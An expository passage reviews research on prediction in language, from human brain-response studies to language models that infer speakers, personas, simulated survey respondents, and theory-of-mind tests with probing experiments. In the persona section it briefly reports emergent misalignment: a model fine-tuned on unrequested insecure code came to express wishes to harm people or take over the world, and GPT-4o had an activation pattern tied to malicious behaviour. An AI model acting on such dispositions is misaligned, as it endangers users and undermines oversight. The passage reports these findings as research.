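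Thirty-two people read such sentences on a screen at two words a second. The less likely an article was, the larger the N400 tended to be. At the top of the head, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.68 for articles and 0.79 for nouns. DeLong and colleagues concluded that readers predict specific words, down to their first sound, and that the more likely a word is, the more strongly they expect it. Pickering and Garrod cited the result as evidence that people predict sounds.

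The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers calculated it from only ten points. They had sorted the articles into ten groups by how likely each one was and averaged the brain responses within each group. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 0.92. The groups were also very uneven, with more than a third of the data in the least likely group and about 4 per cent in the most likely.

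Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 people. They confirmed the result for nouns. The N400 differed by 2.22 microvolts between a noun that nobody expected and one that everybody did. For articles, the difference was only 0.29 microvolts (95 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.67), compared with about 1.25 in the original study. Readers showed a difference about half as large as the new one even before they saw the article.

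The readers were sensitive to the difference between "a" and "an". When they later read sentences like "David found a apple", their brains responded to the mistake in all nine laboratories.

But readers may have predicted "kite" and kept expecting it after reading "an", because the boy could be flying "an old kite". In large collections of English text, a noun comes directly after "a" or "an" only about a third of the time. Nieuwland and colleagues acknowledged this and thought the true effect was probably slightly above zero. Other researchers reanalysed their data using the logarithm of the probabilities and found a small, statistically significant effect. So readers may predict the first sound of a noun, but much less than the 2005 study suggested.

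Other studies have also had trouble showing that people predict the form of words. Freunberger and Roehm (2016), in *Semantic prediction in language comprehension*, had people read German sentences like "The goalkeeper claims that the slick ball was easy to catch". The N400 was smaller for predictable verbs, but a wrong verb ending, as in "easy to catches", made no difference to it. The readers seem to have predicted the meaning without the exact form. Poulton and Nieuwland (2022), in *Can You Hear What's Coming?*, had 48 people listen to sentences and failed to replicate an early brain response that earlier researchers had taken as a sign that listeners predict sounds.

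DeLong et al. (2018) describe a proposal that people predict a word's form only if the words come slowly enough for them to work out its meaning first. This would be expected if listeners predict with their ordinary speaking system, since speakers also choose a meaning before they find the sounds. The 2013 model fits the proposal less well, because its forward model can predict the first sound of a word before the rest is ready.

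Nieuwland and colleagues considered their result a serious challenge to the theory that people predict words by silently producing them. It is a problem for anyone who used the original result to support that theory. But Pickering and Garrod expected readers to rely mostly on association, so even a large effect in a reading experiment wouldn't have been strong evidence for simulation. They had themselves said that several similar experiments couldn't distinguish association from simulation.

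Researchers can get some idea of how far association could go by comparing language models' predictions with people's brain responses. *Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) found that the probabilities from GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, explain several known patterns in the N400, a brain response to words. *Neurophysiological signatures of prediction in language* (León-Cabrera, Hjortdal and colleagues, 2024) reports that probabilities from large enough models match the N400 better than the answers people give when they complete the sentences themselves. A system can therefore make very similar predictions without ever having had a conversation or handled the objects that words name, though this doesn't show that the brain works like GPT-3.

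León-Cabrera and colleagues report a broad consensus that people predict during comprehension, at least under some conditions. In *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, Copeland and Payne (2026) likewise say that researchers have largely stopped asking whether people predict and now ask when, why and how. They examined predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and passes on mainly its prediction errors. They think it explains a lot about reading but probably isn't the only core mechanism.

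### Imitating an accent

To test whether speaking helps people understand speech, Patti Adank, Peter Hagoort and Harold Bekkering (2010) had some of them imitate an unfamiliar accent. They first measured how well each person understood the accent against background noise, then divided everyone into six groups. One group had no training. The other five listened to sentences in the accent and did nothing else, wrote them down, repeated them in their own accent, imitated the accent, or imitated it without being able to hear themselves.

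The people who imitated the accent improved the most. Those who repeated the sentences in their own accent had also listened carefully and spoken aloud, so neither can explain the difference. Pickering and Garrod add that imitation helped about as much when people couldn't hear themselves. This suggests they benefited from making the sounds, not just from hearing more of the accent.

This is some of the best evidence that speaking can improve listening, although the people in the experiment imitated out loud. Pickering and Garrod's theory requires listeners to imitate silently and without instructions. There are signs that they do this, since the muscles of people's tongue and lips become slightly active when they listen to speech, but not when they listen to other sounds. In an experiment by Ito and colleagues (2009), a device that pulled on listeners' cheeks affected whether they heard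 "head" or "had". When D'Ausilio and colleagues (2009) used magnetic pulses to stimulate the part of the brain that controls the lips, people recognised sounds made with the lips faster and more accurately. Stimulating the tongue area had the same effect on sounds made with the tongue.

These effects may mostly matter when speech is hard to hear. Pickering and Garrod accept that magnetic stimulation studies point to a role for the speaking system only when there is background noise. The experiments also concern recognising sounds, and a listener can use her own mouth to tell "head" from "had" without having any idea what the speaker will say next.

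Stephens and colleagues (2010) came closer to studying the prediction of whole remarks when they compared the brain activity of a woman telling a story with that of her listeners. In some areas, the listeners' activity came before the speaker's, and listeners who showed more of this understood the story better. Apparently they were anticipating what she would say. But they could have done so by association, without simulating her, and a story is easier to anticipate when you understand it well.

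### Understanding without being able to speak

Small children understand more than they can say, so people can't need to produce a sentence silently in order to understand it. Helen Benedict (1979) followed eight children and found that they understood 50 words at about 13 months, but didn't say 50 words until about 18 months. Children also understand some grammar before they use it. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff showed toddlers of about 17 months two videos side by side. In one, Big Bird tickled Cookie Monster, and in the other Cookie Monster tickled Big Bird. The toddlers looked longer at the video that matched the sentence they heard, though many of them were still speaking in single words.

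Some adults lose their speech but not their understanding. In 1861 the French doctor Paul Broca described a patient who could say little except "tan" but seemed to understand most of what people said to him. Eric Lenneberg (1962) reported on an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak because of a condition he was born with. The boy had still learned to understand English and could follow complicated instructions.

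Pickering and Garrod can explain most of this, because they never claimed that all understanding depends on prediction. They think people process an unpredictable remark as they hear it, using the ordinary comprehension system. They also say that listeners use some, but not necessarily all, of the processes involved in speaking. Many people can understand a Scottish accent that they couldn't imitate. Similarly, Broca's patient may have been able to find words silently although he could no longer pronounce them.

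Lenneberg's boy is harder to explain this way. According to Pickering and Garrod, people tune their forward models through experience of speaking, and he had none. They would probably say that he relied on association, and they may well be right. But if association can always take over when someone can't speak, cases like his can't refute the model. They do show that this kind of simulation isn't necessary for understanding.

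A fairer test is whether people who speak less well also predict less well. Nivedita Mani and Falk Huettig (2012) had two-year-olds look at pictures while they listened to sentences such as "The boy eats a big cake". Some children looked at the cake before they heard the word. Children who could say more words were better at this, but the number of words they understood made no such difference. Pickering and Garrod would expect this result, although children who talk more may also be ahead in other ways.

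Lesage and colleagues (2012) interfered with prediction directly by applying magnetic stimulation to the cerebellum, which helps to predict the results of movements. Afterwards, people who heard "The man will sail the boat" no longer looked at the boat early. Their eye movements were normal for sentences in which they couldn't predict the object. This fits a forward model well, but the cerebellum also does other things, and may help people to use learned associations.

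In 2018, Pickering and Chiara Gambi proposed a more modest version of the theory. They think that simulation is the most effective way to predict speech, but that it is optional and takes time and effort. Children, older people and those listening to a foreign language use it less, and rely partly on association instead.

This version fits the evidence better. People often predict what a speaker will mean and sometimes predict grammar, but they predict the sound of the next word much less reliably. Listeners also use parts of the speaking system, especially when the speech is noisy or the accent is unfamiliar. It is less clear whether they predict whole remarks by silently producing them. Pickering and Garrod expected people to do this mainly in conversation, but in most of these experiments people read or listened alone and had no reason to prepare a reply.

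## What a language model learns by predicting speakers

People can use their own experience of talking to predict what someone else will say. A language model has no such experience when pretraining starts, and pretraining rewards nothing except good predictions of text. The loss for a text of T tokens is the average of the logarithmic penalties for the individual tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × the sum of log p(token t | all tokens before t), for t = 1 to T

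Different people say different things, so a network that picks up on who is speaking will usually predict better, even though the training formula has no term for speakers.

### Working out who is speaking

A message on a health forum begins "My father went into hospital on Sunday with". The writer might be a physician or a layperson, and the two would probably choose different words. The probability of each possible next word is therefore a weighted average:

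p(word | text) = sum over speakers of p(word | speaker, text) × p(speaker | text)

Here p(word | speaker, text) is the probability that a particular speaker will use the word next, given the text so far, and p(speaker | text) is the probability that this speaker is writing the text.

Suppose a physician and a layperson are equally likely to have written the opening of a message. The next words are "acute decompensated heart failure", which a physician would write here with probability 0.08 and a layperson with probability 0.002. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is a physician is now 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.002), or about 98 per cent.

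The next words are "and they gave him", which we can assume either writer would use. If a physician would then write "furosemide" 30 per cent of the time and a layperson 1 per cent, the right forecast for that word is about 29 per cent. A network that still treated both writers as equally likely would forecast 15.5 per cent, and if "furosemide" did come next, its penalty would be 1.9 instead of 1.2.

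Most texts come without a description of their author, so a network has to infer who is writing from clues such as spelling and jargon. If it uses these clues well, its output will resemble what a typical member of the group suggested by the text so far would write, rather than an average of everybody on the internet.

But a network could also predict "furosemide" after "decompensated" because the two words often occur near each other, without representing a physician.

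### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a toy example to test whether a network would represent the people who wrote its training text. He imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and no label showing which kind.

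Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long, and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then wrote itself, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent fitted the second, and 36 per cent fitted only the authors who believe everything. This was about the same mix of authors as in the encyclopedia. After the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it wrote like that author 89 per cent of the time.

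The last result is important because it shows that the network used the information. A classifier might find traces of the author that don't affect what the network writes.

Product reviews are a more realistic case, since reviewers disagree with each other but are usually consistent within a review. Alec Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. They could use the value of a single unit to distinguish favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones with 92 per cent accuracy. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas takes the unit to represent what the reviewer intends to convey. It might just track how favourable the words are, which in a review is nearly the same thing.

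A model's accuracy can also depend on whose answers it is predicting. Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary introduction, a model gave true answers about 38 per cent of the time. That rose to 58 per cent when the introduction attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the introductions included the answers, so some of the model's mistakes came from predicting a badly informed speaker rather than from lacking the information.

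Andreas claims only that language models sometimes infer a rough and partial picture of a writer's beliefs and aims, which then affects what they write. One of his examples of failure is a GPT-3 passage in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that she always made it for them as a child. Current models rarely make mistakes that obvious. Andreas also didn't think that the network as a whole believed anything about the toy world, since its articles contradicted each other.

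### When predicting is harder than writing

In a blog post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a system trained on human writing can become more capable than the people who wrote it. His main point is that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

One of his examples is a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". Whoever wrote the list could have picked two primes and multiplied them. But the product comes first, so predicting what follows "8633" requires factoring it, which is much harder.

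Other kinds of text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists can report the results they measured, but a predictor would have to work them out in advance. People make mistakes without trying, while predicting those mistakes requires knowing which ones they will make. An author may spend days on a paragraph, but the network has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who convincingly plays an error-prone character without having to be error-prone herself.

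He concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking the way people do. In his view, the models are neither imitators nor simulators.

Some reviewers of the post accepted that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, which is enough to answer his opponents. But one pointed out that the same is true of the tasks people face, since nobody predicts their surroundings perfectly. Another objected that he draws a conclusion about the trained networks from an argument about the training task.

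With the list of primes, for example, a network that can't factor can still recognise a list of numbers and give each of the ten digits a probability of 10 per cent. Its loss is then about 2.3 per digit, compared with nearly zero for perfect prediction. Learning to factor would lower the loss, but training may never produce the necessary adjustments. Such lists are also a tiny part of the training text, so a network of limited size gains more by improving its predictions of other text.

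The training task doesn't rule out simulation either. If a child forgets to carry the one in a sum, the easiest way to predict her answer may be to do the sum and make the same mistake.

### Playing a part

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested describing a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say what the character believes or wants without saying that the network believes or wants it.

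They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it picks an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has picked one when nothing in the text settles which. If you run the end of the game several times from the same point, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers. In terms of the speaker formula, many possible speakers still fit the text, and each new word rules some of them out. (A chatbot that writes private notes before it answers can settle on an object there.)

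Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed this kind of idea further in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They think pretraining teaches a network to produce many personas, which are the characters or kinds of speaker whose words it can continue. In their view, post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. On this view, each training example, like the technical phrase in the hospital message, is evidence about what kind of speaker would say such a thing.

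This could explain why a model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips security holes into your program unasked may well be malicious, so the examples make a malicious speaker more likely. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the model learned to write it without becoming malicious in general. The code was the same in both cases, but someone who writes it on request is only doing what they were asked to do.

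Evidence from inside the networks also supports this. In one study, a pattern of activity that strengthened as GPT-4o began behaving maliciously also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Researchers could strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour by adjusting that pattern. Some of Claude's odder remarks also make sense if its persona draws on human characters. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

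The account is hard to refute, because Marks and colleagues can attribute behaviour that isn't humanlike to a network that plays its character badly. For example, one Claude model worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and corrected itself. They suggest that the network had inconsistent ideas about the Assistant. That may be true, but they could explain almost any mistake in a similar way. They say they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the persona explains.

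### What post-training changes

On the simplest view, post-training changes only which speaker a model predicts. Some behaviour fits this. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with the kind of computer code that might surround those words in a file, rather than with a poem.

But they also found behaviour that doesn't fit. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the model must solve a harmless probability problem (heads) or help poison a city's water supply (tails). The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the more pleasant task, while the same model before post-training usually gave each side about 50 per cent.

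The missing word belonged to the user, so the model wasn't speaking as the Assistant when it gave one result of a fair coin toss a probability of 88 per cent instead of 50. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have carried over to the other speakers the model produces.

Post-training can also reward answers that most people wouldn't think of first, such as 5 cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle. Researchers disagree about how much post-training teaches a model and how much it only brings out abilities the model already had. Networks trained only on rewards, with no human examples, have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, so rewards can teach things that no speaker demonstrated. In one comparison of language models, however, under 1 per cent of the internal features were specific to the post-trained version. A post-trained model's probabilities therefore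 still depend heavily on what people write, but they are no longer simply estimates of it.

### Simulated voters

Social scientists have tried using language models in place of survey respondents. They tell a model that it is, say, a 45-year-old man and a strong Republican, then ask it survey questions. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), this approach became popular after Argyle and colleagues showed that such answers could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys, but others soon found that the answers misrepresented the variation between people.

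Variation in a model's answers is a good test of the speaker formula. Republicans differ from one another, so a model that knows only someone's party and a few other facts should give the range of answers that people fitting that description would give.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that language models don't simulate survey respondents well. They gave three models the profiles of real respondents to American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulated groups as in the real ones, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in opinion. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme and produced less than half the human spread of opinion within each party. Real people tend to form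 opinions one issue at a time, especially if they don't follow politics.

Making the answers more random reduces these correlations, but a simulated person then gives different answers when asked the same questions again. In one model, the usual remedies left answers only 33 to 59 per cent as consistent as those of real people questioned twice, ten days apart. Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each simulated person lasting quirks, such as being more conservative than her party on taxes, but the simulated groups still differed from real ones more than two groups of real people differ from each other.

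Predicting individuals well and reproducing a group are different aims. Suppose 70 per cent of a group support a policy and we know nothing else about them. If you guess "support" for everyone, you will be right 70 per cent of the time, but your simulated group will be unanimous. If you guess "support" at random 70 per cent of the time, your simulated group will have the right share of supporters, but only 58 per cent of your guesses will be correct on average.

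*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models reproduce the spread of human behaviour and predict individuals, using tasks that included economic games and personality questionnaires. The leading general-purpose models showed only 53 to 70 per cent of the human spread. Given a person's demographic details, the best model predicted only 32 per cent of their answers to the personality questions. Even with all of the person's other answers, the best model predicted only 49 per cent.

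Low scores for individuals may partly reflect how little the profiles reveal. Using a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found in *Probable but Not Valid* that even a statistical model fitted to real answers did only 1 per cent better with the profiles than without them. They also describe work by Park and colleagues, who simulated 1,052 Americans. Simulations based on interviews predicted people's answers nearly as well as people's own earlier answers did, and those based only on demographic details did worse.

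Newer models aren't clearly better at this. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines and found that the latest release did worse than an earlier one in five lines and clearly better in none. Post-training may contribute to the uniformity, since it favours one Assistant with good answers, but none of these studies isolates its effect.

### Centaur and the slot machines

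Another approach is to train a model directly on what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by further training Llama, an open model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. The loss covered only the participants' choices, so training did not reward Centaur for predicting the instructions.

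Centaur's developers tested it on participants whose records they had kept out of its training data. Its average penalty was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists had built for the particular tasks. These penalties correspond roughly to giving the actual choice a probability of 64, 56 and 57 per cent respectively. Centaur also predicted choices well in some experiments unlike those it was trained on. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, its responses had 93 per cent of the spread of human responses, but it ranked 18th of the 20 models at predicting individuals.

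Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) objected in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model can predict people well and still behave unlike them when it acts alone. In one of their tasks, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these odds swap after 50 turns. A model that always predicts the player will stick with the same machine will usually be right, because players seldom switch, but if it played by that rule itself, it would never switch.

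When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that no longer paid. The original Llama adapted better, although it was worse at prediction. A simple learning model simulated the players in this comparison, so the result is weaker evidence about real people than it seems. In another task, people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found no such pattern.

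Centaur can still be useful for trying out ideas. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes AI agents that developed theories from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, and reports that such theories can generalise to humans.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur follows instructions. They replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to answer "J" every time, but left in the record of what the participant had done so far. If Centaur had followed the new instruction, it would have predicted "J" throughout. Instead, it still predicted the participants' real choices better than the psychologists' models did, though not as well as with the original instructions. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the answers.

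Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and the participant in the record hadn't always pressed J, so ignoring the order to press J was a good way to predict that participant. But a person doing the same task who read the order would presumably press J.

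## Do language models simulate the people they describe?

Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino. A coworker who didn't hear the order replaces the oat milk with almond milk while Noor isn't looking. Does Noor believe the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk?

This is a false-belief task, like the one about Sally's ball that three-year-olds usually fail. The right answer is oat milk, but a reader who tracked only the milk would say almond. Researchers usually add a second version in which Noor sees the swap, so the right answer is almond milk. Otherwise a program could score well by always naming whatever went into the pitcher first.

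Good language models nearly always answer questions about this story correctly. They might simulate Noor by working out what they would believe in her place. They might apply a rule, such as that people don't know about changes they didn't see. Or their training might have included so many similar stories that they don't need to do either.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Michal Kosinski started the dispute in 2023 by suggesting that mindreading may have emerged in language models by itself. For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant wrote forty new false-belief tasks so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to such stories could mislead the models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of his examples, in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled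 "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 was wrong about what she believed. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) then found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on a range of tests, including tests of false beliefs and misdirection.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and the transparent bag is useful mainly as a warning about tests. Results also depend on a model's size. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and Jones (2026) tested 41 models that anyone can download and found that only 34 per cent were sensitive to what a character could know. None fully accounted for how strongly people respond to the same cue.

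Newer tests often require a model to act on a belief as well as name it. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, used a game in which characters put objects in containers and walk in and out of the room. The model then learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. If that player is a teammate who missed a swap, the model should give up half a point to tell him, but if he already knows, it should pass. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while some newer ones matched people at judging whether a teammate knew the answer. These newer models were right 99.7 per cent of the time when asked directly what a teammate falsely believed. But they chose correctly only 64 per cent of the time when they had to tell true beliefs from false ones and act accordingly, often because they told a teammate something he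 already believed. The best models did almost perfectly once they could reason in writing.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two copies of a model each get a profession and have to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one loosely suits both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. If only the first player is told both professions, it should choose the word that suits the second player's profession, because the second player has no way of guessing which word suits the first's. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this nearly every time, but most of the other models succeeded in only 20 to 30 per cent of games. The player told both professions often chose as if the other player knew them too.

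When neither player knew the other's profession, the common word was the sensible choice, but at least one player usually picked the word for its own profession. These mistakes look like the curse of knowledge in people, which Goldman explains as people letting their own beliefs affect their simulation of someone else. Theory-theorists can also explain such mistakes, so they are weak evidence that the models simulate.

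Current models still struggle with nested beliefs, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people watched the cake's last move together, the question is easy, because a single event determines the answer. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3 of the 120 four-person questions in an older test depended on four different events. It introduced new stories in which every added person makes a difference. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Sol answered 92 per cent of the one-person questions correctly and 32.5 per cent of the four-person ones. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got between 14.5 and 17 per cent of the four-person questions right. With reasoning switched on, the four models averaged about 60 per cent. People, who couldn't look back at the story, got only about 9 per cent of the four-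 and five-person questions right.

A right answer may also hide mistakes about other beliefs in the story. Suppose Alice moves a ball while Bob is away. A model may correctly predict where Bob will look but still treat him as knowing what Alice now believes. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list all the relevant beliefs in a story. The best model scored about 62 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong entries.

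The best models can often identify what another person believes, and some can act on that information. But a model could score well on these tests by simulating the person, by applying a stored rule or largely by matching patterns, so researchers have looked inside the networks to tell these apart.

### Turning Noor into "you"

Aoki and Kawahara (2025) ran the most direct test of simulation in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs’ Theory of Mind*. They reasoned that if a model simulates Noor, its internal state while it works on her story should contain the state it would be in if the same things had happened to the model itself. Of 200 stories like Noor's, Llama-3.1-70B had answered 198 correctly and Qwen2.5-72B had answered 196. They kept only the stories each model got right.

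The experiment went as follows:

1. They rewrote each story in the second person and cut everything the character didn't know. Noor's story became "You fill the pitcher with oat milk", with no coworker and no almond milk, and the possible answers began with "I believe". They also rewrote the version in which Noor sees the swap. In that one, "you" see it too and believe the pitcher contains almond milk.
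2. They ran the models on all the stories and recorded the internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token before the answer. For the "you" stories, they presented the two answers in both orders and averaged the results, so that the state wouldn't reveal whether the right option was "a" or "b".
3. They looked for a matrix W that turns the state for a Noor story, x, into the state for the matching "you" story, y. W had to make |Wx − y|² as small as possible over the training stories, with a small penalty for large entries in W.
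4. On stories they had held back, they changed the Noor state so that W would turn it into the wrong "you" state, the one from the story in which "you" see the swap.

For the last step, they chose the new state x′ to minimise

|Wx′ − t|² + α|x′ − x|²

where t is the state for the story in which "you" believe in almond milk. The second term keeps x′ close to the original, and α sets how much this matters. If α is too small, the change wrecks the state and the model produces something that isn't an answer at all. If it is too large, nothing happens.

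If the model uses the "you" state to work out what Noor believes, it should now answer that she believes the milk is almond, even though the text hasn't changed. Any disturbance might flip some answers, so Aoki and Kawahara also pushed the state towards the "you" story in which the milk is still oat, which should not change the answer. They subtracted the flips in this control from those in the main experiment. The result would be 1 if simulation explained everything and 0 if the intervention did no more than the control.

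The intervention's effect relative to the control peaked at 0.23 for Llama and 0.20 for Qwen. Each model was tested on about 40 held-out stories, so at best the intervention flipped eight or nine more answers than the control did. These peaks are the best of 176 combinations of layer and α, and some other combinations gave results as low as −0.10 and −0.12. With so few stories, part of each peak is probably luck, although both models showed the largest effects in the later layers.

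The small effect may be partly due to the matrix, which has about 67 million entries and which Aoki and Kawahara fitted to fewer than 160 stories. They also point out that a linear map would miss anything the network represents in a more complicated way. They conclude that simulation theory may explain part of how these models work out beliefs, but allow that the models may also use shortcuts.

### The same process or the same answer

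Even a net effect of 1 wouldn't show that the model had taken anybody's perspective. The "you" state that Aoki and Kawahara pushed towards comes from a story whose answer is almond milk. The network might represent "almond milk" in the same way and in the same place whenever it is about to give that answer, whoever the question is about. Pushing Noor's state towards the "you" state would then add that representation, which would be enough to flip the answer. The control doesn't exclude this, because the answer to the control story is oat milk, which the model was going to give anyway.

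The strongest effects in both models came from layer 75 of 80. By that layer, a network has finished most of its computation and is close to producing a word, so one would expect to find a representation of the answer there. A process of imagining Noor's situation would presumably show up in earlier layers.

There is evidence for a shared code of this kind in smaller models. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small part of the internal state that controlled which colour the model gave for Anna's belief. Copying that part from another example could turn "blue" into "red". The same part controlled the answer about the real cup almost as well, at 89 to 95 per cent of full strength. A different part of the state, at the end of the question,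 controlled whether the model answered with Anna's colour or the real one. Changing that part switched the answer between the two colours in every case.

In these models, then, the answer has one format, and a separate switch selects whose version of the facts to report. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, went on to show that much the same switch works for paintings, films, the past and hypothetical situations. A model distinguishes Anna's blue cup from the real red one in largely the same way as it distinguishes a purple flower in a portrait from the real flower. A portrait has no mind to simulate, so using this shared mechanism isn't mental simulation. However, these models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, while the ones Aoki and Kawahara tested had 70 billion or more.

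One could test this by repeating Aoki and Kawahara's experiment with a third kind of story, in which the answer is almond milk but nobody has a belief about it. For example, the pitcher might contain almond milk in a painting on the café wall. If pushing Noor's state towards the painting flips as many answers as pushing it towards "you", the original effect did not depend on putting oneself in her place.

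### Looking up who saw what

In work first posted in 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found a mechanism in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that explains how the model might get Noor's belief without imagining anything. They called it a lookback. In their stories, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model attaches matching tags to Bob, the jar and the beer. When asked what Bob believes is in the jar, it uses the tags for "Bob" and "jar" to retrieve "beer". If Carla could watch Bob, the model uses a second lookup to include his actions in what she knows.

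What a model looks up about a character's belief depends on what that character saw. Steele and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model stories in which two people painted the same cup different colours and an observer saw only one of the painters. When the researchers changed which painter the observer had seen, the model's answer about her belief changed in 99 per cent of cases.

That looks a lot like one of the theory-theorist's principles, that people know what they have seen. But the network need not store the principle as a statement that it could apply to other cases. It might only retrieve information along certain paths, much as a librarian can find a book by its shelf mark without having read it.

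You and colleagues found similar lookups for nested beliefs in Gemma 4 31B (2026) and Qwen3-32B (2025). They hid one paragraph of a story at a time. When a model had the right answer, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event did great damage, but hiding the paragraphs that settled the beliefs in between did much less. If the model had imagined being Amy, who imagines being Ben, and so on down to Dan, the steps in between would probably have mattered more. On four-person questions, 75 per cent of Gemma's mistakes and half of Qwen's were the answer for a shorter chain of people.

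Other researchers have used probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal state. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) tested 12 older models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. They showed each model a story like Noor's, followed by the statement that the pitcher contains almond milk. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether Noor would think it was. The first probe reached 95 per cent accuracy even on the smallest model. The second reached about 80 per cent on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 60 per cent on a Pythia model of similar size, where guessing would give 50.

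The probes' accuracy fell to chance when the researchers trained them on shuffled labels, so they weren't just finding accidental patterns. But changes to the wording that shouldn't matter made Noor's belief harder to read, while the facts remained easy to read. Bortoletto and colleagues also improved the models' answers by adding a fixed pattern of activity to the internal state, so the models seem to use the information about beliefs.

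Probes could read the facts from the earliest layers, but Noor's belief only from the middle ones. That fits Gordon's idea that people start with their own view of a situation and then correct it for the other person. It also fits the more mundane explanation that beliefs take more steps to work out than facts. A network that kept a list of who had seen what would give the same probe results as one that simulated Noor.

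### Putting yourself in Sally's shoes

Some researchers have told models to take another person's perspective. In 2024 Alex Wilf and colleagues introduced SimToM, a two-step method based on simulation theory. The model first rewrites the story to include only what Noor knows, then answers the question from the shortened story. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method. They began the model's answer with the sentence "Let's put ourselves in Noor's shoes" and let the model continue. Both methods raised scores, and the second helped with five kinds of mental state.

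The models may not have improved because they simulated anyone. The shortened story in SimToM doesn't mention almond milk, so the model has little left to get wrong. The difficult part is deciding which sentences to delete, and a model can do that with the rule that people don't know about what they didn't see. The sentence about Noor's shoes may help merely because it makes the model write about Noor before it answers.

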